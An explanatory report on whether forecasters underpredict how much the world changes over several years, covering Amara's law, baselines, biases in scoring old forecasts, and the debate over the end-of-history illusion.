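# Do forecasters underpredict how much the world changes over several years?

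## Defining underprediction of change

Forecasters underpredict change when the world ends up further from its starting point than their forecasts implied. Many people believe that forecasters do this habitually, and that the error grows the further ahead they look. A forecast's horizon is the time between the day it is made and the date it is about, so a forecast made in 2020 about 2025 has a horizon of five years.

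### Amara's law

The best-known form of the belief is Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate the effect of a new technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was an American engineer who became president of the Institute for the Future in 1970. The institute is a non-profit that helps companies and governments think about the long term. A colleague there quoted the law at the top of an obituary, Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008).

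Nobody seems to know when Amara first stated his law. The science writer Matt Ridley could not find out, as he reports in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*. Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked under Amara from 1984, guessed to Ridley that it first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. Amara did not name the law after himself and was uneasy when others did. According to Saffo, Amara regarded it as an observation and a rule of thumb, and vaguer versions of the idea go back to the early 1900s. In the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, Bill Gates wrote that people overestimate how much will change in the next two years and underestimate how much will change in the next ten. The quotation site WIST (2023) gives that as the first use of Gates's wording.

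Amara's law is an aphorism. Amara does not appear to have derived it from scored forecasts, and its wording omits most of what a test would need, such as how long the short run lasts and whose expectations count. The popular versions also disagree. Gates says people underestimate change over ten years, while Ridley thinks they expect too much of an innovation over its first ten years, get it about right at fifteen, and expect too little over twenty. Gates and Ridley therefore predict opposite errors in ten-year forecasts.

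In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein offers a plausible explanation for each half of the law. Early on, designers overlook obstacles to adoption. A product that works in the laboratory still has to get through purchasing departments, compatibility checks, training and users' settled routines. MP3 compression solved the technical problem of moving music across networks, but the music business lacked suitable licences and a workable way to take payment. Later, designers overlook how improvements accumulate. Over two decades, many firms built the missing pieces of what became streaming, which nobody had designed at the outset and which changed how people find and pay for music. Greenstein argues from cases like this one and does not count how often forecasts missed in either direction.

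In a talk summarised in the Long Now Foundation's *Embracing Uncertainty*, Saffo observed that people expect change to follow a straight line, while technologies spread along S-curves, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. Suppose a forecaster expects the share of households with some device to rise by three percentage points a year. After three years the forecaster expects 9% and finds 2%. After ten years the forecaster expects 30% and finds 60%. This fits Amara's law, with overestimation in the short run and underestimation in the long run. But if the device levels off at 80% of households, the straight line passes it in the twenty-seventh year, and the forecaster is back to expecting too much. So even on the most favourable account, long-run underestimation lasts for only part of the curve.

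The larger problem is how people choose the examples. Ridley's are good, but they all involve technologies that went on to succeed. Inventors had perfected dynamos and electric motors by 1885, decades before electricity transformed factories, and in 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 the internet would have mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine. Anyone who starts from today's important inventions and looks back for doubters will find some. Because of this sampling problem, finding them is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

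Cases where people overpredicted change are just as easy to list. In *We’re putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, Andrew Gelman (2018) published a request from his co-blogger Mark Palko for goals that turned out far harder than people around 1970 had expected, starting with the war on cancer. Palko argues that progress between 1945 and 1970 was so rapid that people, including researchers in the relevant fields, assumed the pace would hold or increase, and often promised results within a decade. They expected too much change because they projected their own recent past forward.

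The law is closely related to the "hype cycle" promoted by the consultancy Gartner, in which expectations of a technology peak, collapse and then recover. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for this pattern in Gartner's own technology databases. They found enough inconsistencies to suggest that researchers might do better to add the idea of hype to older models of a technology's life cycle.

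### Three different errors

Amara's law is about the size of an effect. The less precise claim that forecasters expect the future to look too much like the present covers at least three errors, and correcting one can make another worse.

One is a **short median**, a median forecast that implies too little change. A forecaster's median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below. For a group, the median forecast is the middle answer. Suppose a town has 1,000 electric cars, and a planner's median for five years ahead is 2,000. Five years later there are 4,000. The planner correctly predicted growth but foresaw only a third of it. The signed error, which gives the direction of the miss as well as its size, is 2,000 cars toward too little change. The pace ratio, actual change divided by forecast change, is 3 when change is measured in number of cars. A single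 miss like this doesn't show that the planner's medians are short, because half of all outcomes should land above a sound median. But if the planner makes 40 such forecasts for growing quantities and the outcome exceeds the median in 35 of them, the medians are short.

Another form of underprediction is **too little probability on any departure** from the present state. Imagine fifty countries in which the same party has governed for twenty years. An analyst gives each party a 5% chance of losing power within five years, and ten of the fifty lose it. The analyst's most likely outcome, that the party stays in office, occurred in forty countries, but the 5% was too low because 20% of the parties lost power. This is an error of calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The error can't be described as a median forecast too close to the present,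 because losing power is a yes-or-no event and has no median to move.

The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For the ten parties that fell, the analyst's 5% forecast gives a squared gap of 0.95², or about 0.90. For the forty that survived, it gives 0.05², or 0.0025. The average over the fifty is about 0.18. An analyst who had said 20% for every party would have scored 0.16, and one who had ruled out any change would have scored 0.20. These differences are small for what most people would call a serious misjudgement, so a forecaster can badly underrate rare upheavals and still get a respectable score.

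The remaining error is a **narrow range** around a sound median. For example, a metal costs 100 dollars today, and a trader's median forecast for its price in five years is also 100 dollars, with an 80% range of 90 to 110. Over forty forecasts like this one, about half the prices end above the median and half below, as they should, but only sixteen fall inside the range instead of the expected thirty-two. In a sense the trader underpredicted change, because prices moved more than the range allowed for, but moving the median up or down would not have helped. Saffo's "cone of uncertainty" is advice against this error, since it calls for a wider range the further ahead the forecast looks.

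A range that is too narrow is a different error from a median that is too low, though the two are easy to confuse because in both cases the world can change more than the forecaster expected. Widening a range adds probability on both sides. Suppose someone expects solar capacity to grow tenfold in a decade, with a range of eightfold to twelvefold. If that range is too narrow, correcting it means giving more weight to thirtyfold growth and also to hardly any growth. Greenstein's account of the long run is partly an argument for wider ranges. He holds that the ways firms reorganise around a new technology "cannot be forecast", which is a reason to widen the range but not, by itself, a reason to raise the median.

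### Baselines

This report judges forecasts against what two simple methods would have achieved. The no-change baseline is the quantity's current value. The trend baseline starts from that value and adds the average yearly change over some past period for each year of the forecast horizon. If a quantity has risen from 100 to 200 over the past five years, the no-change baseline for five years ahead is 200 and the trend baseline is 300. Assuming a constant percentage rate instead of a constant amount would give 400, so a trend baseline is ambiguous unless its user states which one they used.

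The no-change baseline is surprisingly hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, cites a study of several businesses in which half of the forecasts did no better than assuming no change. One statistical reason is that when a quantity wanders at random, its latest value is the best available forecast, even though the quantity will almost certainly have changed by the forecast date. So the fact that the world changed does not show that a forecaster who stayed close to the present was wrong to do so.

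The trend baseline also has a decent record, at least for the cost of technologies. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) tested trend forecasts against historical records at horizons of up to twenty years. The forecasts showed no statistically significant bias in either direction up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, though the data at those horizons were much sparser. This is in tension with the second half of Amara's law but does not refute it, because the law concerns the effects of technologies and people's expectations, while the test concerned costs and an extrapolation formula. Still, the results gave no reason to predict more change than the cost trend implied just because the horizon was long.

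Forecasters do not reliably beat either the no-change baseline or the trend baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gathered 169 subject experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people whom researchers or tournament organisers have identified as highly accurate in earlier contests, mostly on questions with horizons of about a year or less. On the 38 questions that had known answers, individual participants did not beat either baseline. The group's median forecasts did somewhat better, with weak evidence that they beat the no-change baseline and none that they beat the trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly, and the baselines do well on such questions.

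### Why the direction matters

The same tournament shows that an accuracy score can hide underprediction of AI progress. Some of its questions were about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to score AI systems. Language models did much better than most participants had expected on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and subject experts 8.6%.

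The same group overpredicted change in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50; the actual price was $7.50. Their median forecasts for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Averaging the size of these errors would show that the participants were often wrong, but not that they expected too little change in one field and far too much in another. Forecasters need to know the direction of their errors to decide how to adjust the next forecast.

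Much of the evidence on long forecasts doesn't show whether forecasters predicted too much change or too little. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes assessments of long-range technology forecasts as almost non-existent, and reviews the few there are. In one of them, Fye and colleagues (2013) found that forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded about 38–39% of the time, and those of eleven years or more only 14% of the time. But each forecast named a year for some technological event, and the success rate doesn't show whether the events in the failed forecasts came early, late or never. If most came late or never, these forecasters had overpredicted change.

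If people underpredicted change in every field, a reader could adjust any long-range forecast toward more change without knowing anything else about it. A bias that general should also appear outside technology, for instance in what people expect of their own lives. Psychologists have described an "end-of-history illusion" there, in which adults report having changed a good deal in the past decade but expect to change much less in the next. If the bias exists only in some fields or periods, the same correction would make as many forecasts worse as it made better. It would have improved the tournament's AI forecasts and worsened its climate forecasts. Even within AI, forecasters have erred in both directions. Open Philanthropy (2016) collected accounts of the field's first researchers, many of whom overpredicted change because they thought they would soon understand how people think and could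 then build machines that did the same.

A forecast might say that AI systems will be able to do some demanding job by 2035, with a range from 2031 to 2042. Predicting more change here means predicting an earlier date. If the medians of such forecasts tend to underpredict change, the date should be earlier than 2035. If their ranges tend to be too narrow, the median can stay at 2035, but 2028 and 2050 are both more plausible than the forecaster allowed. If the forecasters tend to overpredict change, as the climate forecasters of 2022 and the AI researchers of the 1950s did, the date should be later. Anyone relying on the forecast has to decide which way to move the date and how far.

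## Sampling forecasts and measuring their error

A researcher can test whether forecasters underpredict change by going back to old forecasts whose outcomes are now known. The answer depends heavily on which forecasts the researcher picks, and the easiest ways of picking them build in a bias. A fair test has five steps, in this order:

1. Collect forecasts without knowing how they turned out.
2. Keep the ones precise enough for someone to judge.
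3. Sort them by horizon: under two years, two to five years, and ten years or more.
4. Score them against the no-change baseline and the trend baseline.
5. Look at the signed errors.

The horizon bands matter because of Amara's law. If forecasters expect too much change over two years and too little over fifteen, their average error across all forecasts could be near zero. Forecasts of five to ten years can have their own band if there are enough of them.

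Forecasters and baselines have to be compared on the same questions, because a Brier score depends on how hard the questions are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate would average 0.25 if the events happen half the time and 0.0475 if they happen 5% of the time, with no difference in skill.

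For yes-or-no questions, the researcher should word each one so that "yes" means a change from the present. The signed error is the share of those changes that happened minus the average forecast. The analyst who gave each of fifty governing parties a 5% chance of losing power, when 20% of them lost it, underestimated the share by 15 percentage points.

### Collecting forecasts without their outcomes

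People tend to look up old forecasts after something dramatic has happened, and this alone makes good forecasters look timid. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* by simulating 10,000 outcomes, scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1. One simulated forecaster made the best possible use of partial information about each outcome. Another, the "extremist", added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all the outcomes, the good forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. Over the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the good forecaster missed by 1.35 on average and the extremist by 1.16.

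Almost all of the good forecaster's misses on those large outcomes predicted too little change, even though the forecasts were sound. Starting from successful inventions and looking back at the forecasts, as Ridley does, has the same effect. It also makes the forecasters who were always most enthusiastic look the most accurate.

Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing a source by a rule that ignores outcomes, such as every forecast in one book, and then grading all of them. Auditors of *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book of long-range forecasts, could do this because it contains a numbered list. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends a similar rule for scoring, which is to group cases by forecast and never by outcome. For example, a researcher can take all the events that were given a 20% chance and count how many happened. Starting with the events that happened and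 counting how many had low forecasts would bring the bias back.

### Why old forecasting exercises teach so little

The second step, keeping only forecasts precise enough to judge, removes much of the historical record. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examined how accurate forecasts looking ten or more years ahead had been. He found only a few systematic evaluations, all of them badly limited, and gave seven reasons why we can learn so little from past forecasting exercises.

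The most basic problem is vague wording. A 1964 forecast expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that the internet would meet this description in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

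Most of the exercises also gave no probabilities, so if half of someone's forecasts came true, nobody can tell whether that person had been 50% confident, which would make it a good result, or 90% confident, which would make it a poor one. The exercises usually didn't allow a comparison with a baseline either, so a high success rate might only mean that the forecasters had stuck to easy questions. Muehlhauser contrasts them with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political experts, in which every question had a complete set of answers, for example that a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Random guessing would get a third of those right, which gives a minimum standard for the experts.

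Three other problems limit what a reader could conclude even from a well-scored exercise. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since in many cases nobody seems to have planned to check their forecasts. Very few studies could show why some forecasts did better than others, as a randomised trial of forecasting methods could. The old questions may also differ too much from the ones a reader cares about today. Tetlock's later tournaments avoided most of these problems, but most of their forecasts looked only one to six months ahead.

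Open Philanthropy paid for a new study of long-range forecasts from the researchers behind the earlier one by Fye and colleagues. The new study treated every forecast as a claim about roughly when something would first happen. For example, it treated a forecast of world population in 2000 as a forecast of the year in which the population would first reach that number. Muehlhauser says this approach led to counterintuitive verdicts, and he advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

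These problems matter less for judging whether forecasters predict too little change than for judging how accurate they are. Without probabilities, nobody can check calibration or the width of a range, but we can still tell whether a single number for a stated year was too high or too low. Weak incentives might make forecasts less accurate without biasing them toward too little change. Vague wording is a more serious problem, because whether a vague forecast counts as too early or too late can depend on who interprets it decades later.

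### The pace ratio on two scales

Suppose a quantity stands at 10, a forecaster expects it to reach 20, and it reaches 40. On a linear scale, the expected change is 10 and the actual change is 30, so the pace ratio is 3. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step, the expected change is one doubling and the actual change is two, so the ratio is 2.

The linear scale is right when the forecast's users care about absolute amounts, such as houses to build or tonnes of carbon dioxide to remove, or when a quantity grows by similar amounts each year. Only the linear scale works for quantities that can reach zero or go negative, such as economic growth. The logarithmic scale is right for things that grow or shrink by percentages, such as the cost of a technology or the number of infections early in an epidemic, and for comparing quantities of very different sizes. Neither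 scale suits a percentage close to its ceiling, because a benchmark score that has reached 95% can't rise by ten more points however fast AI improves.

Measuring error on a linear scale can favour forecasters who predict too little growth, because it penalises a growth rate that is too low less than one that is too high by the same amount. In the example above, the forecaster who expected one doubling too few was off by 20, but someone who expected one doubling too many would have said 80 and been off by 40. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) show in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that the logarithmic error equals the error in the forecast growth rate multiplied by the horizon. When they rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on a logarithmic scale, the ranking of the models changed, and models that had missed the start of an upswing were penalised more heavily.

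For a single forecast of growth, the choice of scale affects how large the error looks but not its direction, because a ratio above 1 on one scale is above 1 on the other. But the direction of an average error over several forecasts can depend on the scale. If a forecaster expected one quantity to grow to 20 and another to grow to 160, and they grew to 40 and 100, the first forecast predicted too little change and the second too much. On a linear scale the errors are 20 and 60, so the average is toward too much change. On a logarithmic scale they are one doubling and about two thirds of a doubling, so the average is toward too little. A researcher should therefore choose the scale for each kind of quantity before seeing the results, and should also report how often outcomes exceeded the median forecast, since that count is the same on any scale.

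The ratio can also be extreme when the forecaster expected almost no change. If a quantity starts at 10, is forecast to reach 10.1, and reaches 11, the ratio is 10, which can dominate an average. The median ratio is therefore safer than the mean.

### The trap of unresolved forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives year 5 as the median date for each of ten milestones. At the end of year 4, a researcher finds that four have happened, in years 2, 3, 3 and 4. Only these four have dates to compare with the forecast, and they came two years early on average. The researcher concludes that the forecaster underpredicted change.

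But the other six can only arrive in year 5 or later. If they arrive in years 5, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 12, the median date of all ten is year 5 and the forecaster was exactly right. If only four have arrived by the end of year 8, most of the milestones are late and the forecaster overpredicted change. The four resolved forecasts would still show the same two years of apparent underprediction.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a perfect forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. When scored on the events resolved so far, even this forecaster's probabilities looked too low until every deadline had passed. The bias also appears in data from Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts. Lehmann had 2,018 events with known outcomes, and only 35 of them had deadlines still in the future. One was whether the Taliban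 would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

Lehmann's remedy is to keep only forecasts whose deadline has passed, and to count every event that missed its deadline as not having happened. With long forecasts, this can delay scoring for decades. The US Geological Survey issued 30-year earthquake probabilities for California in 2008, and nobody can score them under this rule until 2038. It is better to ask forecasters at the start for a probability by the end of each year. If the forecaster with ten milestones had also given each a 35% chance of happening by the end of year 4, the researcher could have scored all ten then and found that four had happened, compared with the three or four the forecast implied.

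Scoring only the questions that have already resolved usually makes forecasters look too cautious, because a change can happen early, while the absence of change can't be confirmed until the deadline. The same bias arises when "yes" means that things stay as they are, but the early answers are then all "no". Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. By 2025 the answer was known to be no, but a yes could not have come before 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set used for testing language models had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another.

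Events without a fixed date can also distort the forecasts themselves, in the opposite direction. Hoga and Lehmann's *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) considers forecasters who prefer to be rewarded sooner. If an event happens, the organisers can score and reward a forecast straight away, but if it doesn't, the forecaster has to wait. Forecasters therefore gain by overstating the probability of events that could happen early. For example, a player who is one win up in a best-of-three series, with an even chance in each match, has a 75% chance of winning the series. A forecaster who values a reward after the second match 20% more than one after the third does best under Brier scoring by reporting about 77%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence that forecasters in a real tournament responded to this incentive, which suggests that forecasts of such events overstate early change.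 A researcher who leaves out unresolved forecasts could conclude that they understate it.

### The revision test

Forecast revisions can reveal bias before the outcomes are known. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability later should raise it now, so a well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should average zero over many questions. If forecasters keep revising toward more change, they probably underpredicted it at the start.

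The test is easy to misapply because it concerns the average size of revisions, not how many go each way. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) explains why good forecasters often move steadily in one direction. Suppose an event could happen at any time and has a 10% chance of happening within ten months. If a month passes without it, the right forecast is about 9%. The forecast had a 99% chance of that small fall and a 1% chance of a jump to 100%, which average out to no change. Anyone watching this one question would probably see only downward revisions. Similarly, someone who thinks a breakthrough is equally likely in any year, given that it hasn't happened yet, will correctly push the median date back by a year for every year that passes without it.

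Lewis suggests checking calibration to tell whether forecasts drift for good reason or because forecasters react slowly to news. If forecasters are slow, their first forecasts may be well calibrated while their later ones become increasingly underconfident. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a more formal check. It shows that a rational person's beliefs should, on average, move by as much as their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions, and uncertainty at probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). A forecaster who goes from 50% to certainty loses 0.25 of uncertainty. If they get there in ten equal steps of five points, the movement is only 0.025, a tenth of what it should be on average. One such slide proves little, but a record full of them suggests that the forecaster reacted too slowly.

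Even a large average revision in one direction may come from one shared surprise. If a war raises energy prices, every economist raises their inflation forecast in the same month, and a thousand revisions reflect a single event. The surprise can also unfold over several rounds of forecasting. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) shows that the bank's inflation forecasts err in the same direction for long stretches, and that they tended to be too low in 2021 and 2022, when inflation was above target. This pattern could mean that the bank biased its forecasts toward its target, or that one inflationary episode surprised it repeatedly. The same ambiguity arises when successive surveys of AI researchers move in one direction.

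### Which questions get asked

People write forecasting questions about changes they expect or fear. Few would think to ask whether Switzerland will still use the franc next year. In Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus counted 2,821 markets for monitoring risks on Kalshi and Polymarket, two sites where people bet money on events. These markets covered dangers such as bank failures and military strikes, and geopolitical risk was the largest category.

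Most of what people fear in a given month doesn't happen. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, and 25 of them (22%) resolved yes. If "yes" mostly meant change, a forecaster who took each question's existence as a sign that the change was likely would have overpredicted it. Hope may have a similar effect, since *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. Forecasters may therefore overpredict change on the questions people ask and still underpredict it in the world at large, because nobody writes questions about developments that nobody has imagined. The Asterisk article cites evidence that markets help to monitor risks but not to detect them, since a story must already be big before it attracts enough bettors.

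Writing questions after the events has the opposite effect. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so a set of questions drawn from them will contain too many changes and make forecasters seem to underpredict change. Paleka and colleagues found that such questions were often too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. One was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

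Tetlock's questions avoid most of this difficulty because each one covers every direction of change. Asking whether a country's growth will speed up, slow down or stay about the same doesn't suggest which answer is right. Researchers can then compare how often experts chose "about the same" with how often it was true. Choosing subjects by rule, such as every country in a region or every series in a statistical yearbook, also helps because the sample then includes dull quantities as well as dramatic ones.

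### Hindsight and shared surprises

A grader who knows what happened may read an old forecast more generously or more harshly than its author intended. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with predictions for the coming year, graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

The choice of baseline also gives graders discretion. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares actual progress with the project's own scenario of very fast AI development. One measure is the METR time horizon, here the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time. Its pace ratio was 1.04 against a central trajectory from the project's model and 0.66 against the curve on the graph originally shared, which contained an error. The report gives both ratios, but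 a less careful grader could have reported only one.

Forecasters can avoid some of this by settling the rules in advance. Muehlhauser describes a Metaculus question about whether certain inventors would produce convincing evidence of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. "Convincing" is vague, so the question named two judges and three physicists to settle any disagreement. For forecasts that are already old, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known essay on AI and states what evidence would overturn each verdict. It marks unresolved forecasts "open" or "too early to grade" instead of counting them as right or wrong.

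Even if every forecast is graded correctly, one cause can affect many of the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues point out that a large share of questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election, and that COVID-19 affected nearly everything. Suppose again that outcomes exceeded the median in 35 of a planner's 40 forecasts. If the forecasts were independent and the medians sound, the chance of at least 35 outcomes exceeding them would be less than one in a million. If the forecasts all concerned one industry over the same three years and one boom drove all the outcomes, a sound forecaster could see a result like that about half the time.

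Giving each forecast equal weight therefore overstates the evidence and favours whichever subject has the most questions. Seven of the fifteen quantities that the AI Futures Project graded concerned computing power. The mean pace was 75% of the scenario's when averaged over all fifteen, but 58–66% when averaged by category. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with different starting dates as well as different deadlines, so that no single event could affect every question. If the median forecasts were sound, the chance of outcomes going beyond them in five out of five unconnected periods would be 1 in 32. This is much weaker evidence than a chance of one in a million, but it is closer to what the data support.

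## Weighing the end-of-history illusion

The best-known evidence that people expect too little change concerns their own lives. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for *The End of History Illusion*. People of every age remembered changing more over the past ten years than they expected to change over the next ten. If this comes from a general habit of mind, forecasters could also expect too little change in technology or politics.

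### The original surveys

The psychologists compared the predictions of people of each age with the memories of people ten years older. They asked some participants, the predictors, how they would answer a questionnaire in ten years' time, and others, the reporters, how they would have answered it ten years earlier. A 30-year-old's forecast for the coming decade, for example, was set against a 40-year-old's memory of the decade just past. The most direct test would have been to record people's predictions and question the same people ten years later, but Gilbert told a radio reporter that the problem was the ten-year wait, according to a transcript from the station WFDD.

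They did this for three kinds of personal change. For personality, participants filled in a ten-item questionnaire on traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. For values, they rated the importance of ten ideals such as success and security. Both measures used absolute change, which counts a rise and a fall of the same size equally. For preferences, participants named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and said whether each had been different ten years ago or would be different in ten years.

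In all three studies the predictors expected less change than the older reporters remembered. The table gives the gap as a standardised regression coefficient, which is 0 when the two groups give the same answers on average.

| What people rated | Participants | Gap, all ages | How the gap varied with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | 0.14 | No detectable difference |
| Values | 2,717 | 0.46 | Smaller in older people; 0.34 among the oldest |
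| Preferences | 7,130 | 0.19 | Smaller in older people; 0.08 among the oldest |

The "oldest" participants are predictors aged 50 and over and reporters aged 60 and over. The personality gap is statistically reliable but small. Whether someone was looking forward or back explains only about 2% of the variation in their answers. Most participants came from the website of a French television programme about happiness. About 80% were women, but the men showed the same pattern.

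In a final experiment, 170 people recruited online said what they would pay for a concert. Some were asked what they would pay today to see their current favourite band play in ten years, and they offered $129 on average. Others were asked what they would pay to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week, and they offered $80. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay for future chances to enjoy their present tastes.

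Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, doubted that this comparison was fair. People looking back may have disliked their old favourite band's later albums or already seen it many times, while people looking forward can't know whether this will happen with their current favourite. A gap in price could therefore reflect changes in the band as well as in the fan's taste.

### Memory, noise and direction

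Jarrett's main complaint was that the surveys contained no data on real change. If 40-year-olds exaggerate how much they have changed, the 30-year-olds' forecasts could be right. The design also assumes that today's 30-year-olds will change as much in their thirties as today's 40-year-olds did.

Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated that people might misremember their past. They chose the preferences partly because people should remember simple facts, such as who their best friend was. They also compared their personality results with Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a long-running survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about nine years apart. The correlation, which equals 1 when nobody changes, was 0.52 between the two MIDUS measurements. In their own sample, it was 0.51 between present and remembered personality and 0.65 between present and predicted personality.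 People seemed to remember about as much change as MIDUS had measured, but to predict less.

This check is weaker than it looks, because MIDUS used a different questionnaire and people don't answer any questionnaire identically twice, even if they haven't changed. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) measured this noise for two short personality tests and found correlations of 0.80 and 0.92 between answers given two weeks apart. This noise inflates actual change, which compares answers from two occasions, but has much less effect on predicted change, because people describe their present and future selves in one sitting. With a two-week correlation of 0.80, a true ten-year correlation of 0.65 would be observed as 0.52. So if the MIDUS questionnaire was that noisy, the predictions could have been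 about right and the memories exaggerated.

Jarrett also pointed out that people may be sure they will change without knowing in which direction. For someone who might become either more or less outgoing, the best prediction is their present score, just as the no-change baseline is hard to beat when a quantity moves at random. Suppose a hundred people each have an even chance of their score rising or falling by one point, and all of them predict no change. Their average predicted change is zero, but their average absolute change is one point. A researcher using absolute change would conclude that all hundred had the illusion.

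Quoidbach and colleagues had also tried to deal with this. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the past ten years and how much they would over the next ten. People could answer without specifying a direction of change, and the gap remained. But this question brings back the problem of memory, since the predictions can only be compared with what other people remember.

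Molouki and colleagues followed the same people over time, so they could measure change without relying on memory. They questioned 155 American college students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students before and after a four-month period that included leaving college. Participants predicted slightly less absolute change than they later remembered, as in the 2013 surveys. But they predicted and remembered much less change than their answers showed. This counts against the idea that people exaggerate their past change, at least over a year or less.

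However, noise may explain part of the result. The general pattern held on every measure except a ten-item personality test, the same one Quoidbach and colleagues had used. Scores on that test were more stable over two weeks than scores on the other personality test.

The students were also too optimistic, expecting to improve and mostly overlooking the chance of getting worse. In the year-long study, average scores on the five personality traits fell for about half of them, by 12 points on a 100-point scale, although this half had predicted a rise of about 4 points. The other half's scores rose by 13 points, after they had predicted a rise of 8. Sorting people by outcome makes any forecast seem to underpredict change, as it does with Ridley's successful inventions, but sorting alone would not make the errors three times as large among those who declined.

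### The dispute over life satisfaction

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction*, later tested ten-year predictions using MIDUS answers from 2,390 Americans who took part in all three waves, roughly nine years apart. Participants rated their lives from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible) and predicted their rating in ten years. In the second wave, the average rating was 7.98 and the average prediction was 8.20. By the third wave, the average rating was 7.94, so on average participants had expected a small improvement that did not happen.

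Younger people overestimated how much their satisfaction would improve, and older people overestimated how much it would decline. Among people who were 30 to 49 when they made the prediction, 56% ended up less satisfied than they had expected and 15% more satisfied. Among those aged 60 and over, 28% ended up less satisfied and 40% more satisfied.

Harris and Busseri also looked at absolute change. By that measure, 38% of participants were accurate, 26% expected too much change and 36% expected too little. They concluded that, contrary to the illusion, most people were accurate or expected too much change. It is equally true that most were accurate or expected too little, and more participants expected too little change than too much.

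Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the same survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that an average can stay stable while individuals change a lot, just as the average height of the lifts in a skyscraper hardly varies while each lift goes up and down. Measured as absolute change, people's satisfaction moved 0.15 points more than they had predicted. The gap was clear among people from their early forties to their early seventies. People over 75 seemed to expect too much change, but they made up less than 4% of the data.

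Busseri and Harris reproduced this result in their reply, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020). In their own sample, the average absolute change was 0.97 points, against a predicted 0.82, a pace ratio of about 1.2. But when they kept the direction of change, people had expected 0.26 points too much improvement. They argued that the direction of change matters as well as its size.

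The two sides agree on the numbers but disagree about which ones bear on the illusion. An average of signed errors can show optimism or pessimism that a group shares, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. An average of absolute change includes both rises and falls but ignores direction. About 6% of all participants predicted a rise and had a fall of the same size, or the reverse, and still count as accurate on absolute change. Percentages show how common each error is but treat a one-point miss the same as a five-point miss.

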